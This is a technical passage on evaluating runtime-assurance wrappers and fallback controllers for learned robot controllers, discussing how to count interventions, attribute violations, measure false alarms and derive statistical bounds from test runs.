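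A wrapper that triggers on exit checks only whether the current state is in R. Since 1.45 is in R, the wrapper allows the action, and the state becomes 1.595 + 0.1 = 1.695. The fallback then takes over and pushes by −0.2 at every step. The state passes through 1.665, 1.631, 1.594, 1.553 and 1.509 before it re-enters R at 1.460, so the machine spends six steps outside R, all with the fallback in control.

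A wrapper with a one-step look-ahead predicts that the action would move the state to 1.695, so it rejects the action. The fallback pushes by −0.2 instead, moving the state to 1.395 without a violation.

The wrapper can also check only the current state but switch to the fallback early, when the state leaves a smaller set inside R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this technique common. With a learned controller that can push by up to 0.5, the smaller set is |x| ≤ 0.91. The fallback is therefore already in control at x = 1.45, and it needs eight steps to bring the state back below 0.91.

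The table compares the triggers over a 100-step run that starts at 1.45. The wrapper returns control as soon as its trigger condition no longer holds, and from then on the learned controller steers towards zero.

| Trigger | Steps under the fallback | Strict | Excluded | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On exit from R | 6 | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| One-step look-ahead | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exit from the smaller set | 8 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

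All three rows use the same learned controller, and excluded safety is the same for each trigger. With a trigger on exit, the fallback is in control whenever the state is outside R, so every violation falls in a fail-safe interval and excluded safety is 100% for any learned controller. If the learned controller outputs +0.1 every time it regains control, for example, the machine spends six to eight steps outside R for each step inside. Strict safety then falls to between 11% and 14%, while excluded safety remains 100%.

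Some designs trigger much earlier. *Learning When to Act* uses a one-step prediction but sets its threshold below the angle at which the backup controller reaches its maximum output, so that the backup always has output in reserve. The scalar fallback reaches its limit at |x| = 0.18. By the same rule, the wrapper would switch to the fallback whenever the predicted state exceeded 0.18, and the fallback could always bring the state to zero in one step. Violations would be very unlikely, but a learned controller that works further from zero would rarely be in control.

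A look-ahead also needs a good model. Jäger and colleagues tested this in 2026 by injecting faults into the active controller of a path-following robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Predicting one control period (50 milliseconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the construction of R, but did not always do so on the real robot. The counts below total their results over three circular tracks and three choices of fallback.

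| Prediction horizon | Interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 48 | 27 |
| 5 periods | 58 | 36 |
| 10 periods | 129 | 3 |
| 15 periods | 70 | 0 |

With the shortest horizon, the robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path. The paper attributes the difference from the simulation to dynamics missing from the model. A one-step look-ahead with a poor model behaves like a trigger on exit, because the robot is already leaving the safe region when the fallback takes over. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name of a paper's trigger alone whether its fail-safe intervals will contain violations.

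### Charging a violation to the controller that caused it

In the exit-trigger run, the fallback is in control when the state is 1.695, but the learned controller's action produced that state. The excluded score removes this step because it assigns each state to the controller that acts next. An evaluator can instead assign each state to the controller whose action produced it. The initial state, which no action produced, is still assigned to the learned controller.

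Under this rule, the learned controller in the exit-trigger run has 94 states, one of them outside R, so its excluded score drops from 100% to 98.9%. With the look-ahead, the score stays at 100%. For the learned controller that outputs +0.1 every time it regains control, the score falls from 100% to nearly zero, because every state it produces after the initial state is outside R.

The rule also changes the score in the 1,000-step example. Suppose the nine steps outside R under the learned controller are nine separate exits, and the switch takes effect one step after each exit, when the state is still outside R. The learned controller then also produced the first state of each fail-safe interval, so nine more violations count against it. The first state after each interval, which is in R, now counts as the fallback's. The learned controller still has 900 states, but 18 of them are now outside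 R, so its excluded score drops from 99.0% to 98.0%. Strict safety doesn't change, because the rule only reassigns steps between the controllers.

For a crash, looking one action back is not enough. In the earlier run where the scalar machine reached 2.15 and later hit its stop, the fallback took the last action before the impact but could no longer prevent the crash.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty when repairing controllers that fail a safety proof. Its algorithm starts from the states where the proof fails and searches for alternative actions that would keep the system safe. If it finds none, intervening at that step would be too late, so it goes back one step and searches again with a horizon one step longer. It repeats this until it finds an action that would have avoided the failure or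 reaches the start of the run.

For a wrapper, the evaluator does not need that search, because the fallback is proven to recover from every state in R. The evaluator goes back from the crash to the last state in R and attributes the crash to the controller that chose the action there. If R is a conservative estimate, the machine may still be able to recover after leaving it, but the proof no longer applies.

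If the fallback's model is accurate and R is invariant under the fallback, the fallback never takes the machine out of R. An exit attributed to the fallback therefore indicates an error in R, the model or the switching logic. The three violations that Jäger and colleagues recorded with a horizon of ten periods illustrate this, although they concern the 1-metre limit instead of R. All three occurred in a design with two fallbacks, when the wrapper switched directly to the faster fallback during an intervention. A score that excludes the fail-safe intervals would have omitted these violations, and attributing every violation to the learned controller would have hidden the fault in the wrapper.

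The log has to record which controller's action reached the motors. *SOTER* reports 104 hours of simulated drone flight, with the advanced controller in charge more than 96% of the time. The fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash the monitor had already switched, but the computer did not run the fallback in time for the drone to recover. If the log starts fail-safe time at the monitor's decision, all 34 crashes fall within fail-safe time and excluded safety counts none of them.

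### Should fail-safe time be excused?

The main argument for excusing the fail-safe intervals is that strict safety depends on how good the fallback is. In the exit-trigger run, the fallback needed six steps to bring the state back into R. A fallback that could push by 0.5 would have needed only one, moving the state from 1.695 to 1.365. Strict safety would have risen from 94% to 99% with no change to the learned controller. A developer comparing two learned controllers has good reason to remove the fallback's effect, especially if the controllers ran with different fallbacks.

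Many designs do not require the learned controller to ensure safety. *Learning When to Act* states that reinforcement learning's role in its system is to maximise performance within the limits that the wrapper sets. On this view, a violation during recovery is a fault of the wrapper, so counting it against the network makes little sense.

However, a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether the learned controller or the fallback is steering. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a fail-safe manoeuvre to satisfy the safety constraints throughout the transition to its final low-risk state. A score that ignores the transition cannot show whether a vehicle meets this requirement. The fallback also cannot always undo what the learned controller did. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that runtime assurance is useful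 only while the system remains controllable.

The learned controller also influences which steps the evaluator leaves out, which creates a selection problem. Suppose a course has 800 easy steps and 200 hard ones, and both controllers handle the easy ones safely. One controller attempts the hard steps itself and keeps the machine in R for 180 of them, so its excluded score is 98%. The other proposes unsafe actions at every hard step, so a look-ahead wrapper overrides it on all 200 and its excluded score is 100%. The unassisted safe fraction reverses the order, with 98% for the first controller and 80% for the second.

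A humanoid-robot experiment shows the same kind of distortion in a related measure. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, tested filters that look for a permitted action, meaning one that satisfies all of the robot's collision constraints at once. On steps where no such action existed, they measured how badly each filter violated the constraints. They separately reported the share of steps on which a permitted action did exist, and the simplest filter often had a higher share than the better ones. When it found no permitted action, it passed the original command through. Because the simulation let bodies pass through obstacles, the robot then swung through them into free space, where the constraints were easy to satisfy, and this reduced the number of steps without a permitted action.

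An evaluator can reasonably leave out certain intervals if they set the rule in advance. Jäger and colleagues ran their wrapper around a neural network trained to imitate manual driving and reported about one brief intervention per run over three runs. They ignored interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attributed to discontinuities there. Their explanation may well be right, but readers can judge such an exclusion more easily when the unfiltered figures appear next to the filtered ones.

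On balance, the case against excusing fail-safe time is stronger when the claim is that a machine is safe, so such claims should rest on strict safety. Excluded safety is useful for developing the learned controller if the evaluator counts exits against the controller that caused them and also publishes the unassisted safe fraction. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against putting different kinds of guarantee under one unqualified safety label, and the same caution applies to a figure labelled only "safety" that leaves out a tenth of the run.

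Even the unassisted safe fraction depends partly on the wrapper. In the comparison of triggers, it ranged from 92% to 99% for the same controller, only because the wrappers activated at different times. Measuring the learned controller alone requires tests with the wrapper off.

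## Counting and classifying interventions

The three safety scores depend on how many steps the fallback controls, but not on how those steps are spread over a run or what happens during them. Suppose two learned controllers each run for 1,000 steps, and the scalar machine's fallback, which pushes by −0.2, controls 100 steps in each run.

| Figure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 10% | 10% |
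| Fail-safe intervals | 50 | 2 |
| Mean duration | 2 steps | 50 steps |
| Mean change to the action | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Failed recoveries | 0 of 50 | 1 of 2 |

Controller A often drifts to the edge of R and then pushes back slightly too weakly, with −0.1 instead of −0.2. The fallback corrects this within two steps. Controller B rarely reaches the edge, but when it does, it pushes outward with +0.5. Recovery then takes a long time, and in one case it fails. B is more dangerous, although both controllers have the same intervention rate.

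The number of intervals shows how often the learned controller gets into situations that require the fallback, and their average duration shows how long the fallback takes to resolve them. The intervention rate is the number of intervals times their average duration, divided by the length of the run. The size of the change shows how far the learned controller's action was from the one required.

### What the log should hold

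The log should record the state at every time step, the action the learned controller proposed, the action that reached the motors, and which controller chose it. An overridden proposal is easy to leave out because the machine never executes it, but without it nobody can calculate how much the intervention changed the action. The log should also record why each fail-safe interval began and whether it ended because the wrapper returned control, the machine broke a limit, or the run stopped with the fallback still in charge.

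The evaluator must also decide when one interval ends and the next begins. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains walking controllers in simulation with a recovery policy as the fallback. Under its training rule, a new interval starts whenever the robot leaves its safe region again, even straight after returning. An interval provisionally counts as a success if data collection stops before the recovery ends. Both choices can lower the failure rate. For example, suppose a robot leaves the region and returns twice, then leaves a third time and falls, all within a few steps. The training rule gives one failure in three intervals, whereas an evaluator who merges intervals that close together would count one failure in one interval.

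### How often recovery fails

In SafeExplorer, the recovery policy takes over when the robot's height and tilt stray too far from its normal standing pose. The permitted distance grows during training. The robots are HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional, two-legged runner), Ant (a four-legged robot), and a model of the Unitree Go1 (a commercial robot dog). The last row of the table shows results for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no recovery policy.

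| Figure | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training steps under the recovery policy | 7.8% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Mean duration of an interval | 4.9 steps (0.25 s) | 159 steps (8 s) | about 20 steps (0.2 s) |
| Failed recoveries per interval | 0.21% | 8.72% | at most 2.96% |
| Falls while training the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Falls while training the learned controller | 15 | 866 | 830 |
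| Falls with standard PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |

Ant has the highest intervention rate, measured as a share of steps, but the fewest separate interventions. Dividing that rate by the mean length of an intervention gives about 16 interventions per 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah, 6 on Go1 and fewer than 2 on Ant. Ant's recovery policy is weak and slow, so each intervention lasts longer.

The shares are averages over all of training, but the recovery policy's share of steps fell steeply during that time. By the end, the recovery policy no longer intervened on HalfCheetah or Ant, and on Go1 it controlled about 5% of steps. The Go1 average is an estimate because the detailed logs cover only the first 6.2 million of 16 million steps. Daneshmand and colleagues also cannot reconstruct the distribution of durations from the logs, so it is unclear whether Ant's 159 steps are typical or the result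 of a few very long recoveries.

The recovery success rate comes from rerunning the recovery policy from every state in which a robot had left its safe region during one training run. These replays do not fit the fall counts well. On HalfCheetah, the run contained 80,546 exits, so a failure rate of 0.21% implies about 170 falls, but the ten training runs averaged 15 falls. Either that run was unusual or the replays were harder than the original situations. Counting failures directly in the training log would avoid the problem.

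The failure rate also depends on the learned controller, because that controller determines the states in which the fallback takes over. Daneshmand and colleagues tested a version of their method that uses the same recovery policy but does not learn from successful recoveries. On Ant, this version left the safe region about twice as often as the full method, and 29.6% of its exits ended in failure, compared with 8.7%. The comparison rests on one run of each version, but the gap is large. An evaluator should therefore measure failed recoveries with the learned controller that the machine will use.

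The result depends heavily on whether the falls in the fourth row are counted. Without them, the method reduces falls by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. Counting all of them against a single training run lowers the factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. These smaller factors apply to a developer who has no recovery policy yet and would have to train one on the same kind of machine. A developer who reuses one recovery policy for forty runs gets factors of 200, 29 and 18. A fallback that fails too often can be worse than none. On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies led to roughly three times as many falls as standard PPO.

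### When a changed action counts as an intervention

An optimisation-based filter can change an action by any amount. Reducing the scalar controller's push from +0.5 to just under +0.35, as in the earlier example, is clearly an intervention. But the filter's solver might return +0.4999 for a permitted push of +0.5 only because of rounding.

The usual answer is a threshold. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, count a step as an intervention if

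‖u_safe − u_nom‖ > ε,

where u_nom is the action the learned controller proposed, u_safe is the action the filter returned, and ε is the threshold.

The intervention rate can depend heavily on ε, the threshold above which a change to the action counts as an intervention. Suppose that over 100 steps a filter changes the action by 0.0001 on 60 steps, by 0.02 on 30 and by 0.15 on 10. The intervention rate is 100% with ε = 0, 40% with ε = 0.001 and 10% with ε = 0.05. An evaluator should fix ε before the test, set it above the solver's rounding error and publish it with the rate. Publishing a histogram of the changes is better still, because readers can then apply their own threshold. If the action has several components with different units or ranges, the evaluator should first divide each one by its range. Otherwise the component with the largest numbers dominates the result.

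Graded blending is harder to count, because both controllers may contribute to every action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a weighted average:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the risk in the current state. If the learned controller proposes +0.1, the fallback proposes −0.2, and λ is 0.25, then the machine executes +0.025.

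If a system blends the learned controller's action with the fallback's, giving the fallback weight λ, an intervention rate needs a cut-off for λ, and no value is obviously right. Suppose λ is 0.1 at every step of one run, while in another it is 1 at a tenth of the steps and 0 at the rest. Counting every step with λ above 0 gives intervention rates of 100% and 10%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rates are 0% and 10%. The mean of λ needs no cut-off and is 0.1 in both runs. Under a plain switch, λ is always 0 or 1, so its mean equals the ordinary intervention rate, which is the share of steps under the fallback.

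The mean of λ still leaves out the size of the change, which is λ times the distance between the two proposed actions. If both controllers propose the same action, even a λ of 0.9 changes nothing. The timing of the blend is also partly a design choice. In Cao and colleagues' system, a sharpness parameter determines whether blending starts early and gradually or late and abruptly. An evaluator should therefore publish the mean and distribution of λ, the mean change to the action, and the blending setting used.

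### When the filter has no permitted action

A low intervention rate can mean that the learned controller rarely needs correction or that the filter cannot correct it. Kushwaha and Biron's study shows both cases.

Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the machine with a longer list of quantities chosen so that their changes are nearly linear. A function h measures the distance to a safety limit and is negative once the machine has crossed it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

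predicted next h ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ,

where ρ is an allowance for errors in the model. The setting η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.9 and no model error, the machine may use up 90% of its remaining distance in one step, so a lower η is stricter.

Sometimes no action within the motors' limits satisfies this condition, so the filter relaxes it by an amount called slack. The proof of the filter's guarantee requires the original condition, so the guarantee does not hold at such a step. Kushwaha and Biron therefore report a slack rate, the share of steps with any slack, separately from the violation and intervention rates. The machine may still be safe after a step with slack, so slack does not necessarily mean that recovery failed.

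In tests of stricter settings on a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, the filter intervened on 85% of steps with η = 0.7, and the robot exceeded the limit on only 6.7%. The robot also barely learned to walk, so the low violation rate is little evidence of a good controller. With η = 0.5, the robot exceeded the limit on 84.5% of steps, although the filter intervened on only 6.2%. The motors usually could not meet such a strict condition, so the filter kept relaxing it. A low intervention rate alone therefore does not show that a controller hardly needs a filter. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but the difference between the settings is too large to ignore.

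With the standard setting of η = 0.9, the robot broke the limit on 37.0% of steps and a second running robot did so on 82.8%, both with high slack rates. On a simulated drone, the violation rate was 0.4% and slack was rare. On a cart-pole that had to follow a moving target, the filter intervened on about 0.02% of steps by the end of training, with almost no slack and a violation rate of zero.

The zero for the cart-pole is doubtful, however. The stated limits are 0.2 metres either side of the centre, and h is the distance from the cart to a limit, so h cannot exceed 0.4 while the cart is between them, but the paper gives a minimum h of 1.81 for this task. The filter may have used a much wider limit than the stated one. A log of the limits as well as the rates would show whether it did.

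### False alarms and misses

The figures so far describe what the wrapper did. To judge whether it should have intervened, an evaluator has to compare the interventions with the danger.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a simulated six-rotor drone that has to stay inside a box of airspace, its safety envelope, in random wind. The fallback turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, and it stays in control until the flight ends. In this study the learned part is the switching rule, while the main controller is an ordinary autopilot. They sort flights by whether the fallback took over and whether the drone left the envelope. With invented counts for 1,000 flights, the table might look like this:

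| | Stayed in the envelope | Left the envelope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback used | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Fallback not used | 670 | 10 | 680 |

The 10 flights that left the envelope without any intervention are misses. In 670 flights, the wrapper correctly did not intervene. In 20, the drone left the envelope even though the fallback took over, perhaps because the switch came too late. In 300, the fallback took over and the drone stayed inside. Some of these interventions prevented an exit, and others were false alarms because the drone would have stayed inside anyway. The log doesn't show which are which, because it doesn't record what would have happened without the intervention.

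Replaying each flight in simulation with the same wind and the wrapper off shows which interventions were needed. The 680 flights without an intervention turn out as before, including the 10 that left the envelope. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 flights leave it in the replay. Then 240 of the 320 interventions were needed and 80 were false alarms. The miss rate is 10 out of the 250 dangerous flights, or 4%. The false-alarm rate is 80 out of the 750 harmless flights, or 10.7%. False alarms also make up 80 of the 320 interventions, or 25%, so the evaluator has to say which of these two percentages a table contains.

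Replays can also show when the fallback itself causes harm. For example, a drone under a parachute could drift out of the envelope on a flight that the autopilot would have completed safely. In the table, this case looks the same as a late intervention.

A real machine cannot repeat a run under identical conditions, so the evaluator must use a simulator, and any error in the simulator's model carries over to the judgment of whether the intervention was needed. The log must contain the state at the moment of the intervention and the random numbers behind any disturbance. If the learned controller chooses its actions partly at random, the evaluator needs multiple replays and can only estimate the probability that the intervention was needed.

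If the wrapper returns control during a run, each interval needs its own replay. Whether an alarm was justified also depends on what counts as danger. In the earlier example at x = 1.5, the rejected push of +0.5 would have taken the scalar machine to 2.15, so the alarm was justified if the danger is leaving R. But if the learned controller had pushed back with −0.5 from then on, the state would have gone to 1.865 and then back towards zero, well short of the hard stop at 3. In that case, the same alarm was false if the danger is hitting the stop. Intervening was still right, because the wrapper could not predict what the learned controller would do next.

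### The operating curve

Most triggers have a setting that makes them more or less cautious. In the drone study, the simplest switch opens the parachute when the drone comes within a chosen distance of the envelope's edge. A larger distance leads to fewer exits but more false alarms. A single two-by-two table describes only one setting, so Lazarus and colleagues repeat the test at several settings and plot the results as a System Operating Characteristic curve. The horizontal axis shows how often the fallback takes over, and the vertical axis shows how often the drone stays inside the envelope. The paper also calls the vertical axis the rate of conflict, which does not fit its statement that points nearer the upper left are better.

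All the switches and the autopilot without a fallback ran with the same random seed. The learned switch, a linear rule based on the drone's speed, the wind and the distance to the edge, did better than the distance rule throughout. This is an early use of the curve for this kind of wrapper, and it gives a fairer comparison than testing each switch at a single setting.

Two reference lines make such a curve easier to read. The wind in the study was strong enough to push the autopilot out of the envelope on about a quarter of flights. A switch that never intervenes therefore keeps the drone inside 75% of the time. Suppose the fallback always works if it takes over at the start of a flight, and a switch triggers it at random on a share a of flights. The drone then stays inside on a share

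0.75 + 0.25a

of flights. A switch that does no better than this has learned nothing about danger. A perfect switch intervenes only on flights that need it, which gives 0.75 + a until the result reaches 1. No switch can reach the upper left corner itself, because a quarter of the flights really do need the fallback. In the example with invented counts, the fallback takes over on 32% of flights. A random switch would then keep the drone inside on 83% of flights and a perfect one on all of them. The wrapper in the table manages 97%.

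Later work has gone beyond plotting misses and sets a limit on them in advance. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, study an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to find its position on a runway. In 20 simulated runs without their method, rain ruined the network's estimates and the aircraft left the runway every time. Their monitor watches an anomaly score and hands over to a fallback that does not need the camera. A miss means that the monitor has raised no alarm by the first time step at which the estimate's error exceeds a fixed bound. They prove that

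miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + d,

where δ is a tolerance that the engineer chooses, n is the number of test runs with such a fault that they used to calibrate the monitor, and d measures how much conditions have changed since then. If conditions are the same, d is zero. With 99 faults, for example, the second term is 1%, so a δ of 4% keeps the miss rate to 5% or less. With fewer than 20 faults, the only way to guarantee 5% is to raise an alarm every time.

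An alarm that comes long before the fault also counts as a detection here, so the bound does not limit false alarms. Sinha and colleagues point out that a monitor that always triggers the fallback would satisfy the safety condition but be useless. They report a low false-alarm rate in their aircraft simulations, but they do not guarantee it as they do the limit on misses. Their definition of a fault is practical in simulation, where the true position is known, because an evaluator can check whether the estimate was already wrong at the moment of the alarm without replaying the run. This check cannot establish whether the aircraft would have left the runway.

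### Fallback frequency next to collision rate

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for reporting fallback frequency alongside collision rate, and gives both for simulated robot-arm tasks, with 600 episodes per configuration. A learned model ranks 16 candidate actions, and a separate safety shield rejects any that break a fixed rule. The fallback takes over only if the shield rejects all 16, so the paper lists rejections and fallbacks separately.

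| Configuration | Collisions | Fallback used | Robot got stuck | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, no shield | 18% | 0% | 12% | 54% |
| Ranking only | 9% | 0% | 10% | 59% |
| Shield only | 4% | 11% | 17% | 55% |
| Random choice with shield | 7% | 12% | 22% | 31% |
| Ranking and shield | 3% | 8% | 9% | 62% |

A robot that chooses actions at random behind a shield collides less often than one that ranks its actions without a shield, but comparing them on collisions alone is misleading. The other columns show that the shield accounts for the lower collision rate and that the robot choosing at random completes far fewer tasks.

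The argument for publishing both figures is sound, but the table shows that they are not enough. The shield alone and random choice with the shield have almost the same fallback frequency, at 11% and 12%, but they differ in how often the robot gets stuck and how often it finishes its task. Adding the ranking to the shield lowered collisions from 4% to 3% and fallback use from 11% to 8%, but with 600 episodes each, neither drop is statistically clear.

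A single fallback frequency also mixes events of very different seriousness. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to back up, then to find a new plan, and finally calls a human operator. A robot that pauses briefly in 8% of episodes needs much less supervision than one that calls for help in 8% of them. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each stage, although its results table gives only one combined figure.

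## Choosing starting states and the number of runs

Every score and intervention rate is measured on a particular set of runs. The evaluator chooses where those runs start, how long they last and how many there are, and each choice can change the result even though the controller stays the same.

### Where the runs start

Suppose a learned controller for the scalar machine pushes towards zero but never with more than 0.15, whereas the fallback can use 0.2. By the same arithmetic as for the fallback, it brings the machine back from any state with |x| below 1.5 and from none beyond that. R is still |x| < 2. Without a wrapper, long runs give these results:

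| Starting states | Distance from zero | Runs that stay in R |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over R | below 2 | 75% |
| Near the boundary | 1.8 to 2 | 0% |
| Normal operation | up to 0.5 | 100% |

Uniform starts measure how much of the recoverable region the controller can handle. Boundary starts test it where it has the least room for error. Starts from normal operation predict how it will perform in service, but only if the evaluator collected them under conditions similar to those in service. With an accurate look-ahead wrapper, strict safety would be 100% in all three rows, and the rows would differ in intervention rate instead.

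Uniform sampling also places more starts near the region's boundary as the number of state variables grows. Shrinking a region to 90% of its width in every direction leaves 0.9ⁿ of its volume, where n is the number of variables. The outer layer that this removes therefore contains 19% of uniform starts with two variables, 47% with six and 72% with twelve, the number in a full quadrotor model.

Published tests often start well inside the limits. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, simulated a quadrotor that had to stay on one side of a line. Every run started at least a metre from the line, at no more than 1 metre per second in each direction, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the controller would fail from closer or faster starts.

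### How long the runs last

With uniform starts, 91% of the scalar controller's runs are still in R after 5 steps, 85% after 10, 79% after 20 and 75% after 50. An evaluator who stops after 5 steps misses more than half of the failures.

A short run cannot show convergence either. Runs that start at 1.49 and 1.51 are at 1.474 and 1.526 after ten steps, so they look much the same, but the first eventually returns to zero and the second leaves R on step 42.

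A finite run can show convergence if it ends in a set from which return is already proven, like the verified inner layer of Malik and colleagues. Work on approximate model predictive control uses the same idea. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every control cycle. To save computing time, engineers train a network to imitate its decisions, and then have to verify the network. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) follows each run until it enters a terminal set, where a controller with a proof takes over. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) also counts a run as unsafe if it has not reached the set within a time limit. On the scalar machine, a limit of 50 steps would err on the side of caution by wrongly failing the start at 1.49, which needs 52 steps to get close enough to zero for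 the controller to finish in one push.

When disturbances are random, the chance of failure grows with the length of the run, so a safety claim needs to state its horizon. If a controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, it fails in 1% of 100-step runs, 9.5% of 1,000-step runs and 63% of 10,000-step runs. Rabiei and colleagues define safety over a finite horizon because, they note, it generally can't be guaranteed forever under unbounded noise. The training horizon is a poor choice for the test. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) found that many cart-pole networks earned a perfect reward over that horizon but became unstable in longer simulations.

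### What a clean record supports

Suppose a controller fails with probability p on a run whose start comes from a fixed distribution. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Let β be the risk of error that the evaluator accepts (not the relative safety rate from earlier). If (1 − p)ᴺ is below β, a clean record would be too surprising, so the evaluator rules out that p. The largest p that survives satisfies

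(1 − p)ᴺ = β, so p = 1 − β^(1/N) ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3. If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/300, or 1%. The 95% confidence means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Rabiei and colleagues tested each setting of their quadrotor's inner controller from 100 starts, and report a failure probability of 0.0 for most settings. Their tolerance was 2.5%, but 100 runs without a failure only support an upper limit of 3% at 95% confidence, and they would have needed 119 such runs to support 2.5%. Trakas and colleagues report this kind of result better, printing a 95% upper limit of 1.5% next to each result of 0 failures in 200 runs.

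If some runs fail, the evaluator replaces (1 − p)ᴺ with the binomial probability of seeing that many failures or fewer. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. The evaluator must also correct for testing several controllers and keeping those that pass, as *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) does for its candidate policies. With ten controllers, each would need about 525 runs without a failure to keep the overall risk of wrongly passing any of them at 5%.

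Looser formulas need more runs to support the same claim. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, verified networks for two coupled masses and for a pendulum on a cart. For each system, they simulated 20,000 starts and fitted an ellipsoid that excluded every start that failed. They then drew 40,000 new starts, and none of those inside the ellipsoid failed. The new starts were essential because the ellipsoid had been fitted to exclude all failures among the first 20,000.

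From these results, Karg and Lucia conclude with over 99.9% confidence that at least 98.5% of runs from the first ellipsoid and 97.0% from the second are safe. They use Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin does not shrink when no run fails. Their stated confidence implies at least 16,900 new starts in the first ellipsoid and 4,200 in the second. With that many starts, the zero-failure bound gives 99.96% and 99.8%. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when results vary little. For 300 runs without a failure, at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure rate at 7.8%, the common form of the Bernstein bound at 2.9% and the zero-failure bound at 1%.

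These bounds do not hold if the evaluator tuned the controller on the test runs. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) therefore generates separate scenarios for design and validation.

### One run is one observation

Ten runs of 1,000 steps count as ten observations, because the starting state determines the rest of each run. If all 10,000 time steps are in R, the formula with N = 10 gives a limit of 26%. Using N = 10,000 would give 0.03%, which is too low. The controller that can push with only 0.15 fails in a quarter of its runs, yet it has a 5.6% chance of producing this same record from ten uniform starts.

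*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* draws starting states independently and marks each whole trajectory as a pass or a fail. The trajectories are therefore independent of each other, although the steps within each one are not.

Scores per time step can be treated similarly. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) studies a network with a fallback and calculates the share of steps in each episode on which the system applies the network's action. Steps lost to early termination count as zero. Each episode contributes one number between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average. With 300 episodes, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, however long the episodes are. Reducing the margin to one point requires about 18,400 episodes.

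### Stopping when the record looks good

The bound also assumes that the evaluator fixed N in advance. Suppose the evaluator plans to stop after 299 runs if there have been no failures, but to continue to 473 if there has been one and to 628 if there have been two. Each stopping point is valid on its own, but when all three are allowed, a controller with a failure probability just above 1% passes about 9% of tests instead of 5%.

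More frequent checks make this worse. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good robot policies, running a standard significance test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. The test wrongly found the new policy better in 16.1% of comparisons, about three times the intended rate.

The method that Trakas and colleagues published in October 2026 allows a check after every observation. It tests the hypothesis that an unwanted event has a probability of at least 10% at every step. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. Each step without the event multiplies it by 1.05, and each step with the event multiplies it by 0.55. If the probability really is 10%, the average factor is

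0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

and if the probability is higher, the average is lower. The evidence therefore does not grow on average while the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. An evaluator can watch the evidence continuously and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the event never occurs. One event cancels about twelve clean steps.

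The steps do not have to be independent, because the hypothesis concerns the probability of the event given everything that has happened so far.

The two factors depend on a setting called the gain. At the largest allowed gain, the factor is 1.11 for a clean step and 0 for an event. The evidence then reaches 20 after 29 clean steps, the same number the zero-failure bound requires for a 10% limit, but a single event sets it to 0 permanently. Trakas and colleagues average the evidence over several gains so that the result depends less on the choice of any one gain.

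The same calculation works for whole runs. For a failure limit of 1% and a gain of one half, the evaluator needs 601 runs if none fail, or 739 if one fails. A plan with a fixed number of runs needs 299 and 473 respectively, so being able to stop at any time requires many more runs.

In the original application, the event is a model error larger than the filter's safety margin in a single step. A certificate means that the risk of this event was below the limit at some earlier step, and using it later requires a bound on how fast the risk can rise. It provides little information about whole runs. With the 30% limit per step used in the maze tests, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set exceeds 97% within ten steps of the earliest possible certificate. The actual probability may be far lower, but an evaluator who wants a limit for whole runs should test whole runs.

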